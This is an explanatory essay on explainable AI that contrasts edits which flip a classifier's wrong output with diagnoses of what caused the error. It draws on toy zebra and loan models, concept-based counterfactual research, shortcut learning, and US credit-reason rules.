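# Explanations that repair a model's output and explanations of why it erred

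## Two questions about a model's mistake

Researchers in explainable AI, a field of machine learning, look for the reasons behind a model's outputs. Many of the models they study are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into "zebra" and "not zebra", or loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". When a classifier gets a case wrong, we can ask two different questions: what change would have made the output right, and what made it wrong?

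"What change would have made the output right?" and "What made it wrong?" sound similar, so an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to the other. The answer to the first is a correcting edit, which is a change to the input, or to something inside the model, that turns the wrong output into the right one. The answer to the second is a diagnosis, which names the fault, meaning the property of the model, its training or its surroundings that produced the error. For example, a driver who starts a car with a flat battery by rolling it downhill has found a correcting edit, but the diagnosis is the flat battery.

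Researchers make a similar distinction for model outputs in general. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) separates "why" questions from "why not" questions. When Alice is refused a loan, the "why" answer is that her annual income is $20,000, and the "why not" answer is that $35,000 would have made her eligible. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) formally defines answers to the same two questions. The answer to "why this prediction?" is a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction however the other features change (a sufficient reason), and the answer to "how can it be changed?" is a smallest set of features whose alteration is enough to change the prediction.

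Neither pair quite covers mistakes. Alice's income may be the whole reason for the refusal, which may still be an error because the bank's model puts its cutoff in the wrong place. The question "Why this output?" is about the model as it stands, while "What made it wrong?" is also about how the model differs from one that would have got the case right.

### Scores, concepts and edits

A classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold. It outputs "zebra" if the score is above the threshold and "not zebra" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. A correcting edit moves a misclassified input across that boundary to the correct side.

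An image classifier takes pixels as input, and an edit described in pixels means little to a person. Researchers are therefore interested in concepts that people have words for, such as stripes, snow and grass. A neural network has no component labelled "stripes", so researchers look for the concept in the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute on the way from pixels to score.

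The usual method for finding a concept vector comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for stripes, they run pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. How closely an image's activations align with this vector measures how strongly stripes are present in it. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler variant, which subtracts the average activations of the random pictures from those of the striped ones. Both methods return a vector even for a set of unrelated photographs, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit many times, typically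 500, with new random pictures each time, and trust a concept only if the results are consistent.

A concept edit leaves the photograph unchanged and adds or removes a concept by moving the activations, usually along the concept's vector. The rest of the network then computes a new score. Ideally the edit affects no other concept, but Canizales and colleagues note that erasing one concept can shift the strength of others.

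Correcting edits can also be made to the input, and a description of such an edit has an older name, "counterfactual explanation". It describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to people subject to automated decisions. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and is refused a loan, but would have received it with an income of £45,000. They acknowledged that such an explanation describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model and does not convey the model's internal logic.

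### The zebra and the savanna

Suppose a model scores images on two concepts, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and outputs "zebra" whenever

z = 2·stripes + 3·savanna − 3

is above 0. Someone gives it a photograph of a zebra with stripes at 0.5 and savanna at 0.4, perhaps an animal in the middle distance with trees behind it. The score is 1.0 + 1.2 − 3 = −0.8, and the model gets it wrong.

What change would have made the output right? The score has to rise by a little over 0.8. Each unit of savanna adds 3, so raising savanna by about 0.27 is enough. Each unit of stripes adds 2, so raising stripes by just over 0.4 also works. So does raising stripes by 0.13 and savanna by 0.19, as do infinitely many other combinations. For real models, Canizales and colleagues report that a single image can have hundreds or thousands of minimal explanations.

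If we choose between edits by size, the choice depends on the units. Here the savanna edit is smaller than the stripes edit, 0.27 against 0.4. If savanna were measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the same edit would have a size of 2.7 and the stripes edit would be smaller, although the model would behave exactly as before.

What made it wrong? For that it helps to have a model that does the job properly. Take

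z' = 4·stripes − 1.6

which ignores the background. It scores the same photograph 2.0 − 1.6 = +0.4, a zebra. So the stripes in the picture were sufficient, for any model that went by stripes. The fault is the weight of 3 on savanna. So much of the score rides on the background that stripes cannot carry an image over the threshold by themselves: at full strength, with no savanna at all, they bring it only to 2 − 3 = −1.

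A correct explanation of a model's mistake may not provide an edit that repairs the output. Setting the faulty weight to 0 without changing the other numbers lowers the photograph's score from −0.8 to −2.0, so the output is still wrong. The modest weight on stripes and the high threshold of 3 only make sense alongside the background cue, so the model needs to be retrained with all three numbers free to be adjusted.

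### Shortcuts, and what counts as a fault

For this model, savanna is a shortcut, a feature that correlated with the right answer in training but does not make that answer right. Many authors call much the same thing a "spurious correlation". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples of shortcuts. Networks that recognise cows on grassland fail to recognise them at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

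The problem persists. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) finds that object recognition falls steadily as the background becomes less related in meaning to the object. Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test images often carry the same correlation as the training images, so accuracy stays high until the model is used on images where the correlation breaks. The zebra model is an example. On a typical training picture, with stripes at 0.8 and savanna at 0.9, it scores +1.3 and the sound model scores +1.6. On a picture of a horse in a paddock, with stripes at 0 and savanna at 0.3, it scores −2.1 and the sound model scores −1.6. If the test set contains only pictures like these, the two models classify every picture the same way and so have the same accuracy.

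Some of these correlations exist in the world, since zebras live on savanna. Others come from how someone gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws this distinction and adds that the task determines which features are spurious. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the weight on savanna would be fine and the weight on stripes would be the shortcut.

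So whether something counts as a fault depends on what somebody wanted from the model. Reliability engineers include a similar element of judgement in their definition. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and call it active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. The weight on savanna is present for every image the model scores, but it is dormant for most pictures of zebras.

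In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort model bugs by source: the training data, the model's parameters, or the input at the time of use. They planted a data bug like the one in the zebra example by putting every bird in a training set against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The resulting model could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. Both "bad weights" and "a lopsided set of photographs" correctly describe such a fault, and which description is more useful depends on which of the two the person reading the diagnosis can change.

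### When the right concept is not on the list

Concept edits are chosen from a list of concepts that somebody has to write. If the list contains "stripes" but not "savanna", a method that searches it for a correcting edit can only find the edit that adds more stripes, so it reports "faint stripes".

Raising stripes from 0.5 to 0.91 brings the score to +0.02, which makes the output "zebra", so the report is true as a repair. But it is false as a diagnosis, because the sound model needs stripes only just above 0.4 and the photograph already had 0.5. The usual check on such a report is to make the edit and see whether the output flips. Here it does, so the check passes, but the person running it learns nothing about the savanna.

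The phrase "faint stripes" comes from *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022), which uses it for a zebra that a classifier mistook for a dog. The paper introduces a method that searches for concept edits that would correct a model's mistake. Abid and colleagues also tested the method with the crucial concept missing from its list. In one training set every dog appeared with snow, and when they removed "snow" from the list, the method's top five concepts for the model's mistakes were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. They regard such lists as hints at the missing concept. Mountain is a fair hint, but it is harder to see how someone who did not already suspect snow would infer it from minibike and headlight.

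### What an overseer needs from the answer

A person overseeing a model rarely cares about just one photograph. An edit that corrects the model's output on that photograph may not work on any other. A diagnosis should predict other errors and show what to change, which also lets us test rival diagnoses against each other. Below are the two models' outputs on two new images, with the original for comparison.

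| Image | Stripes | Savanna | Faulty model (z) | Sound model (z') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original zebra | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| A zebra close up in a zoo | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| A kudu, an antelope with thin stripes, on open savanna | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.2 | −1.2 |

Someone who believes the model erred because the stripes were faint will expect it to classify the zoo zebra correctly, since that zebra's stripes are as strong as they can be, and will have no reason to expect errors on antelopes. But the faulty model fails to classify the zoo zebra as a zebra, and it classifies the kudu as one. Someone who knows about the model's weight on savanna will expect both errors.

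The two explanations also suggest different remedies. "Faint stripes" suggests sharpening the photographs or collecting more photographs of zebras with pale markings. If the new photographs also come from the savanna, retraining on them could easily leave the shortcut in place. The savanna diagnosis suggests adding photographs of zebras in zoos and snow, and of savanna without zebras. The overseer wants what Avižienis and colleagues call fault removal (reducing the number and severity of faults) and fault forecasting (estimating how many faults remain, how often they will cause trouble and with what consequences). "Faint stripes" helps with neither, even though the edit it describes corrects the model's output.

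This also applies beyond pictures. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests how well models diagnose AI agents' failures, gives credit for identifying a step where changing one action still leads to success. That step is not always where the failure began.

Researchers disagree about how well a correcting edit explains a model's mistake. Some hold that an edit explains the mistake if it is small, realistic and expressed in concepts people understand. Others are more sceptical and hold that the edit shows only how to get another output, which is useful for recourse (a change a person could make to get a better decision) but does not show why the model erred. The most demanding view is that an explanation must give the actual cause of the error, so a change that merely happens to flip the output does not qualify.

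## The view that a correcting edit explains the mistake

The case for treating a correcting edit as an explanation starts from interventionism, a theory in the philosophy of science. On this theory, explaining an outcome means saying what it depends on, that is, what one thing someone could have changed to make it turn out differently. A correcting edit seems to provide this information. For example, adding snow to a picture of a dog, with everything else left the same, changes the model's answer from "cat" to "dog".

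### Explaining by intervening

Physicists can derive the electric field around a long charged wire from Coulomb's law, the amount of charge and the shape of the wire. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), the philosopher James Woodward holds that this derivation explains the field because the same law also gives the field for other charges and shapes, such as a wire bent into a circle. The derivation therefore shows that the field depends on charge and shape, but not on whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward calls questions about the effects of such changes "what if things had been different" questions, and thinks that answering a range of them is enough for an explanation.

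Woodward considers only what-ifs in which a factor is changed by what he calls an intervention. An intervention must be the whole reason that the factor changes, must affect the outcome only through that factor, and must not be correlated with the outcome's other causes. For example, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. There is a sense in which the storm would not have happened if the barometer had not fallen, but turning the barometer's needle by hand, which is the kind of change Woodward allows, does not affect the weather.

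Some explanations of this kind apply more widely than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* compares Hooke's law, which gives a spring's pull for each amount of stretch until the spring breaks, with the law of gravitation, which holds over a far wider range. A relationship that holds under more interventions can be used to answer more what-if questions. By the same measure, an edit that corrects the model's output on a thousand photographs explains a good deal more than an edit that corrects it on only one.

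Machine learning models suit the theory unusually well because anyone who has a model can rerun it with one input changed and the others held fixed, which is impossible with yesterday's weather. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applied Woodward's definition of a cause to counterfactual explanations and concluded that they always identify at least one cause of the output, although that cause may be a group of inputs that have to change together.

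Baron also found that these explanations can be true but incomplete, because most methods look for the smallest change that flips the output. If a small rise in income and a somewhat larger rise in savings would each have got someone a loan, income and savings are both causes of the refusal, but the method may return only income.

Woodward was more cautious about particular events, which would include a model misclassifying a single photograph. He limited his 1997 account to regularities and averages, leaving out particular events, where two causes may each be sufficient or one may produce the effect before another can. He believed the account could be extended to them, but did not argue for this there.

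### A search over concepts

Abid and colleagues' method, conceptual counterfactual explanations, intervenes in this way on concepts inside an image classifier. It starts from a bank of 170 concepts, including objects such as mirrors, settings such as streets, textures such as metal, and image qualities such as blurriness. Abid and colleagues learned each concept's vector using Kim and colleagues' method, training a linear classifier to separate the activations of 100 pictures with the concept from those of 100 without. They took the activations from the penultimate layer, just before the layer that computes the class scores. The linear classifier was a support vector machine, which leaves as wide a gap as it can between the two groups. They kept a concept only if its classifier was right on at least 70% of held-out pictures, which excluded mouse (68%) and awning (66%) and left 168 concepts.

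The search looks for a weight w for each concept, which is how much of the concept to add, or to remove if w is negative. One unit is the largest amount of the concept in the pictures used to learn it, so a weight of 1 on redness adds as much redness as the reddest of those pictures had. This mostly solves the problem of units, though the unit now depends on which pictures someone collected.

The best weights are those that minimise this sum:

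cross-entropy loss after the edit + 0.1 · (sum of the absolute weights) + 0.01 · (length of w as a vector)

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right class. It is 2.3 when that probability is 10% and 0.1 when it is 90%, so reducing it moves the model towards the right answer. The second term drives most of the weights to zero, which leaves a short list of concepts that a person can read, and the third discourages very large weights. Minimising the sum may not correct the output, because the correction may reduce the loss by less than it increases the penalties on the concept weights.

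Bounds on the weights keep the edits within what the pictures in the bank contain. Suppose the snow classifier gives a reading above 0 when snow is present, and its highest reading on the bank's pictures is 2.0. If a photograph has a reading of −0.5, the search can add at most (2.0 + 0.5) / 2.0 = 1.25 units of snow, which brings it level with the snowiest picture. If a photograph has a reading of 0.3, it already has snow, so the search cannot add more. The same rules apply in reverse to removal, so the search cannot remove a concept that is absent.

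Abid and colleagues find the weights using projected gradient descent. At each step, the program changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the sum fastest, then moves any weight outside its bounds back to the nearest permitted value. It repeats this until the weights settle, which takes less than 0.3 seconds per image. The concepts with the largest weights are the explanation.

Shortcuts will probably appear near the top of that list, because the search penalizes a unit of change in any concept about equally. The correction with the smallest penalty therefore changes the concept that moves the score most, which in the zebra model is savanna. But the search could miss a shortcut. If a model gave stripes slightly more weight than savanna, stripes would rank first, and the weight on savanna could still be a fault.

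### Twenty planted shortcuts

Abid and colleagues tested whether the method finds real faults by building models whose faults they knew. They trained each of 20 models on 750 pictures to tell cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants apart. In each model's training pictures, one animal always appeared with the same extra thing, such as snow with the dogs or a keyboard with the cats. The models came to rely on the extra thing to very different degrees. The dogs-with-snow model was 76% accurate on pictures with snow and 12% accurate on pictures without it, while the elephants-with-buildings model was 82% accurate with buildings and 72% accurate without them.

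They then took 50 pictures that each model got wrong, all showing the animal without its usual companion, and checked whether the planted concept was among the top three.

| Method | Planted concept in the top three (mean) | Median rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactual explanations | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| The same, trying one concept at a time | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| CoCoX, an earlier method for counterfactuals made of concepts | 0.73 | 4.63 |
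| Conceptual counterfactual explanations on a control model | 0.04 | 32.3 |
| Concepts picked at random | 0.02 | 82.65 |

The comparison with CoCoX is slightly unreliable, because CoCoX's public code did not include the algorithm and Abid and colleagues had to implement it themselves. The comparison with the one-at-a-time method is more interesting. This method skips the joint search, adds the full amount of each concept separately, and ranks the concepts by how much each one raises the score of the correct class. It does nearly as well, so the joint search adds little on this test.

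The best evidence in the table is the control model. Abid and colleagues trained it on a random mix of pictures with no planted shortcut, then ran the same search on the same test pictures. Its lists differed from those of the models with planted shortcuts, so the search does not rank a concept first simply because the picture lacks it. If it did, "add snow" might come out on top for any model given a picture of a dog on a sofa, and the control model would have produced the same lists.

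The comparison is clean because Abid and colleagues trained only the final layer of each network, so the activations and the concept vectors were the same for every model. The models differed only in what that layer had learned from its training pictures. In Woodward's terms, the researchers intervened on the fault itself and watched the explanation change with it.

The control model's average is 0.04, but the rate varies widely between scenarios. In 17 of the 20, the planted concept never reached the model's top three, but it did so on 50% of the pictures for dogs with horses and 66% for birds with water. (The 20 individual figures average 0.067, not 0.04, but the difference is small next to 0.95.) Overall, the planted concept is about 14 times as likely to appear when the model has the shortcut as when it does not. For birds with water the ratio is 96 to 66, or about 1.5, so finding "water"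 on the list for a misclassified bird is very weak evidence that the model relies on water.

The control may also make the method look slightly better than it is. The test pictures were ones the shortcut models got wrong, and if the control model got some of them right, it had less to correct. A control model that also got every test picture wrong would be a fairer comparison.

In a smaller experiment, Abid and colleagues introduced a known cause of error into the image itself. They took a photograph of a green Granny Smith apple that a network recognised and gradually turned it grey. As the network's confidence fell, the correcting edit gave more weight to greenness. They repeated this with 25 photographs, and all but a few showed the same trend.

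### Skin and chest images

Abid and colleagues also tried the method on two medical models in which nobody had planted anything. One sorts photographs of skin into 114 conditions with 20% accuracy. They added eight concepts to the bank for it, including dark skin, skin hair and several kinds of blur, and learned most of them from 25 pairs of pictures. The training set for allergic contact dermatitis, a rash, had 259 pictures of the lightest skin types and 24 of the darkest. The model misclassified 24 test pictures of this rash on dark skin, and for 23 of them dark skin was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction.

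The other model looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its training images, from the US National Institutes of Health, all showed the chest from the front or back. For each of the 150 side views from Stanford's hospitals that the model got wrong, the first concept to remove was "lateral view."

Both answers fit the known gaps in the training data, which counts in the method's favour. But neither experiment has a control. All 24 skin photographs showed dark skin and all 150 X-rays were side views, so the search always had that concept available to remove. Running the same skin photographs through a model trained on a balanced set, as in the animal experiments, would show whether "dark skin" is still listed. A model that gets four in five pictures wrong must also have faults besides a shortage of dark skin in its training data.

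A dermatologist and a cardiologist reviewed the results. The dermatologist judged the explanations to be "plausible reasons why these images may have been difficult to classify", and the cardiologist expected a model that had never trained on side views to do badly on them. Both confirmed only that the explanations were plausible. Medical training helps someone see that a photograph is blurred or that hair covers the rash, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether the blur caused this particular model's mistake.

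On some skin photographs, the search also suggested "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues think the vectors for these concepts may resemble skin textures for which the bank has no concept, and they advise users to discard such suggestions. This is a sensible way to tidy the list, but it also removes a warning sign, because a user who keeps only the reasonable concepts will end up with a plausible explanation whatever the model is doing.

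### Weak, missing and unplanned shortcuts

The main objection to the animal experiments is that the shortcuts were easy to find, for reasons an overseer cannot count on. Abid and colleagues planted the shortcuts, made them as strong as possible, and included them all in the concept bank. Because they trained only the final layer, each fault was also directly above the layer where the search makes its edits.

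A test in the paper's appendix answers part of the objection. Abid and colleagues weakened the link by including the planted concept in only some of the training pictures of the animal. Once about 20% of those pictures contained it, the search found the concept in most of the scenarios. This is a good result, and the weaker link is probably closer to what real training sets are like.

Another test left the planted concept out of the bank, as in the case of the missing snow. How useful the substitutes are depends on what else is in the bank. With "bed" gone, the top five for dogs were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which together clearly suggest a bed. With "building" gone, the top five for elephants were horse, cow, pedestal, car and bucket, which seem to give little hint of a building. The larger problem is that the method always returns a list, and nothing in the list shows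 when the concept that matters is missing.

Even with a complete bank, the first concept is often not the shortcut. When the model was trained on pictures of dogs with snow, the top two concepts were sometimes "dog" and "muzzle". Adding these concepts to a picture of a dog can correct the answer to "dog", but it doesn't explain the mistake. Abid and colleagues therefore report the top three concepts, and readers have to work out which one is the shortcut.

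They also extended the method to a batch of mistakes by looking for one set of weights that lowers the average loss over all of them. This fits the interventionist idea of a better explanation, since an edit has to work on many pictures to score well. In the planted scenarios, the method ranked the shortcut among the main causes of the batch's mistakes.

There is at least one report of edits revealing a shortcut that nobody had planted. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2022 workshop paper, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues counted how often the smallest edits added or removed each concept across many images, and found a bias in a classifier's training set that they had not known about. This is only one case, but it is the kind needed to support the view, because the researchers could not have steered the method towards an answer they already had.

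### What later methods changed

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether a classifier's accuracy shows that its concept vector stands for the intended concept. They trained an ordinary classifier for a concept such as "horse" and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second "horse" classifier with only those mistakes as positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second kind averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind.

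Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues name Abid and colleagues among those who rely on accuracy. The two groups used different networks, so the numbers do not carry over exactly, but an average of 74% would exceed the 70% cutoff for the concept bank. The two kinds of vector also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.44 for the vectors of "sink" and "toilet". So an edit labelled "add horse" may largely add fields and fences. This would undermine a central part of the interventionist argument, because an edit that affects the output by routes other than the horse is not an intervention on the horse.

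More accurate concept vectors help. In *Navigating Neural Space* by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), subtracting average activations gives vectors closer to a concept's true direction than linear classifiers do. Pahde and colleagues could measure this because they had inserted the concepts themselves, such as a time stamped on some pictures of melanoma. The classifiers were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, the task they are trained for, but partly because they used unrelated features. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) goes further and learns directions in pairs, one for detecting a concept and one for writing it into the activations. In one example, replacing "building" with "airplane" in a picture of a driveway changes the network's answer to "runway".

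Others edit the image itself, so people can see the change. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to change only the regions that matter most to the prediction. *Spatial Compositional Counterfactuals in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds location to edits in models that predict from named concepts, showing where in the image a concept would have to grow or shrink.

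When people can see an edit, they can disagree with the model about whether it should change the label. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, used street scenes that a classifier labels "stop" or "move". Their program computes a minimal set of objects to add, remove or replace, and an image generator makes these edits one at a time until the label changes. Volunteers marked where in the same sequences they thought the label should change. For DenseNet, a conventional image network, volunteers thought the label should change after 2.2 edits on average, while the network changed it after 5.2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that also accepts images, the figures were 1.3 and 2.2.

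In one scene a car blocks the road. Removing the car was enough to change the volunteers' and Claude's answers. DenseNet still answered "stop" after that edit and changed its answer only after the sixth, by which time the generator had erased a pavement and a building and added a strange halo. This does not show that the building explains DenseNet's answer. Spanos and colleagues conclude that explanations in human concepts may mislead for networks like DenseNet, although they describe their survey as small. Their result limits the view that a correcting edit explains the mistake, because an edit made of human concepts can explain a model's mistake only if the model's output depends on those concepts.

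A successful edit can correct a mistake without showing what caused it. *Concept-SAE* (2025) corrects a classifier that labels some photographs of men as female. The classifier's activations for "beard" and "adam's apple" are low on these photographs, and raising them to the maximum changes the answer to "male". A man's beard activation could be low because he has a beard that the network failed to detect, or because he is clean-shaven, in which case the network relies too much on beards. The same edit corrects the answer in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

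In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) hope that interventions on a model's internals will let people find and fix the causes of bad behaviour. But they acknowledge a related difficulty. Several features can appear to drive the same behaviour, and there is often no principled way to pick out the true cause. They ask for claims that a further test could refute. For the clean-shaven man, an easy test is to check whether the classifier also calls bearded women male.

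The most promising development treats an edit as evidence about the model and asks a person to judge it. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) distinguishes "true" counterfactuals, which flip the output by changing a feature that determines the correct answer, from "false" ones, which flip it by changing a feature that is only correlated with the answer. The false ones are more useful for diagnosis. If changing only the wall behind someone flips the output from "not smiling" to "smiling", the model is wrongly relying on the wall.

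Delzer and Bender interpret such edits in the same way, and want several for each image, each changing a single concept, so that together they cover everything the model relies on. That would partly close the gap that Baron found. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) applies the idea by having a teacher give feedback on the edited images and using that feedback to correct the model. On five datasets, this removed shortcuts better than the alternatives, without anyone having to know the shortcuts beforehand.

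A person still has to recognise a false counterfactual by looking at it, which is easier with a wall than with a medical scan. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to remove the need for that person. It maps how strongly each concept inside a vision model contributes to the others, and flags concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased images. The method found suspicious concepts for "freight car" and "hummingbird" without human labels, but it requires a set of images free of the bias in question.

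## The view that a correcting edit only shows how to get another output

Researchers who study recourse start with a person who needs a different decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. A useful answer tells the applicant what to change before applying again, but it need not explain why the bank's model gave a low score. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) state in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that the changes their method finds do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction.

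Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better one. Their method is much better suited to telling people what to change than to helping them understand the decision.

### What the search minimises

For a person with features x, Wachter and colleagues look for edited features x' that minimise

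λ·(f(x') − target)² + d(x, x')

Here f is the model, "target" is the score the person wants, and d measures the size of the edit. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the edit small. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score after the edit is close enough to the target.

The distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

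d(x, x') = sum over features k of |x_k − x'_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values of feature k and the median value. As in Abid and colleagues' search, adding up absolute changes tends to keep the list of edits short. (In images, a similar search often finds adversarial examples, changes so slight that people barely see them.)

Neither formula has a term for what produced the original output. The original features appear only in the distance term, and the original score, f(x), does not appear. The target is the score the person wants, even if it is the wrong one, so the search works the same way whether the model was right or wrong to refuse them. The search also holds the model's weights fixed, but a fault like the zebra model's weight on savanna arises in training, which holds the data fixed and searches for the weights.

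As with the zebra model, the nearest edit depends on the units, which here come from the lender's own data. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two competing lenders. In the first lender's data, a year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in the second's, to $10,000. Suppose both use the same model, and an applicant could qualify either by earning $7,000 more or by staying in their job another year. For the first lender, the raise is equivalent to 1.4 years, so the nearest edit is to stay in the job. For the second, it is equivalent to 0.7 years, so the nearest edit is to earn more. The lenders would give the applicant different explanations of the same refusal by the same model.

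An edit can reveal the fault when it lies in the applicant's records. Wachter and colleagues point out that someone who learns that a low income led to a refusal can contest the refusal if the lender's figure is wrong. If a bank has recorded £30,000 for a person who earns £45,000, the statement "you would have received the loan with an income of £45,000" shows which field to correct. But the applicant has to notice the error, because the search for an edit doesn't check whether the recorded income is right. If the records are correct and the fault is in the model, checking the records won't reveal it.

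### Edits a person can carry out

Wachter and colleagues' search may recommend something impossible, such as being younger. Ustun and colleagues rule this out by looking for the action a that has

the smallest cost(a; x), such that f(x + a) = +1 and a is in A(x)

where +1 means approval and A(x) is the set of changes this person could make. For example, people can gain a PhD but not lose one, and nobody can hold half a credit card. The method works on linear models, which score people by a weighted sum of their features. It either finds the cheapest action or proves that there is none, in which case the person cannot get approval from that model whatever they do. Even feasible advice can fail if the changes affect each other, as when someone moves to a better-paid job and so resets their length of employment.

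Restricting the edits in this way gives better advice but a worse explanation. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 0 on

score = 0.1·(income in thousands of dollars) − 4·(ever defaulted) − 3

where "ever defaulted" is 1 for anyone who has ever failed to repay a loan and 0 for everyone else. An applicant who earns $50,000 and defaulted fifteen years ago scores 5 − 4 − 3 = −2. Nobody can undo a default, so the only action left is to earn $20,000 more. Without the default, the applicant would have scored +2, and an income of $30,000 would have been enough. The default took away twice as many points as the applicant was short by, but the restriction excludes it from the answer before the search begins.

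Ustun and colleagues found a similar feature in real data. They trained models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers to predict who would default. When they strengthened a penalty that makes a model use fewer features, the error rate barely changed, but fewer people had any recourse. They traced the problem to a feature that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one that recorded only recent defaults. They find such a feature by comparing what happens when it is fixed with what happens when people can change it, so the diagnosis depended on considering an edit that no customer could make.

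In another experiment, the researchers knew the fault in advance. They trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. The median young adult rejected by the first model had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles to get approval, compared with at least 66 percentiles under the second. For a typical 28-year-old, the second model's list of possible changes had one entry, about late payments. Nobody could tell from that entry that the training data had left out people of that age. The effect of the fault became visible only when the researchers compared the two models across many people by how much each person had to change to get approval.

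### Principal reasons

US lenders have long had to give applicants the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues argue that these reasons serve a different goal from counterfactual explanations. Principal reasons work more like a justification, since applicants deserve to know which factors counted most against them, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives practical guidance on getting a different decision.

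A counterfactual explanation measures how far the applicant is from the decision boundary, so it tends to pick out small shortfalls that the applicant could correct. The methods that US regulators suggest for finding principal reasons instead compare the applicant with other applicants, so they tend to pick out the largest shortfalls, including ones that nobody could correct.

One of these methods compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In the example above, suppose one in ten of those people had defaulted and their average income was $35,000.

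| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Ever defaulted | −4.0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

The principal reason for the denial is the applicant's default. Income is not a reason, because the applicant earns more than the average person who barely passed. But the only advice the applicant can act on is to earn $20,000 more, and someone given only that advice would naturally conclude that the lender considered their income too low.

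Barocas and colleagues are especially worried about this when the feature is race. A counterfactual explanation could conceal that a decision depended largely on race and lead the applicant to believe it depended on things they control. The US law that requires lenders to give reasons is an anti-discrimination law, so such an explanation would defeat much of its purpose.

Principal reasons are not a diagnosis either. The applicant learns from "Ever defaulted" what counted against them, but not whether it should have taken 4 points off their score or whether a default from fifteen years ago should count at all.

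### What the law asks for

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if its connection with repaying loans is unclear.

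However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The lender also does not have to tell applicants what would get them accepted.

The requirement to give principal reasons remains in force as of December 2026. The CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusal notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not change the regulation. The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, and two organisations sued over this in October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

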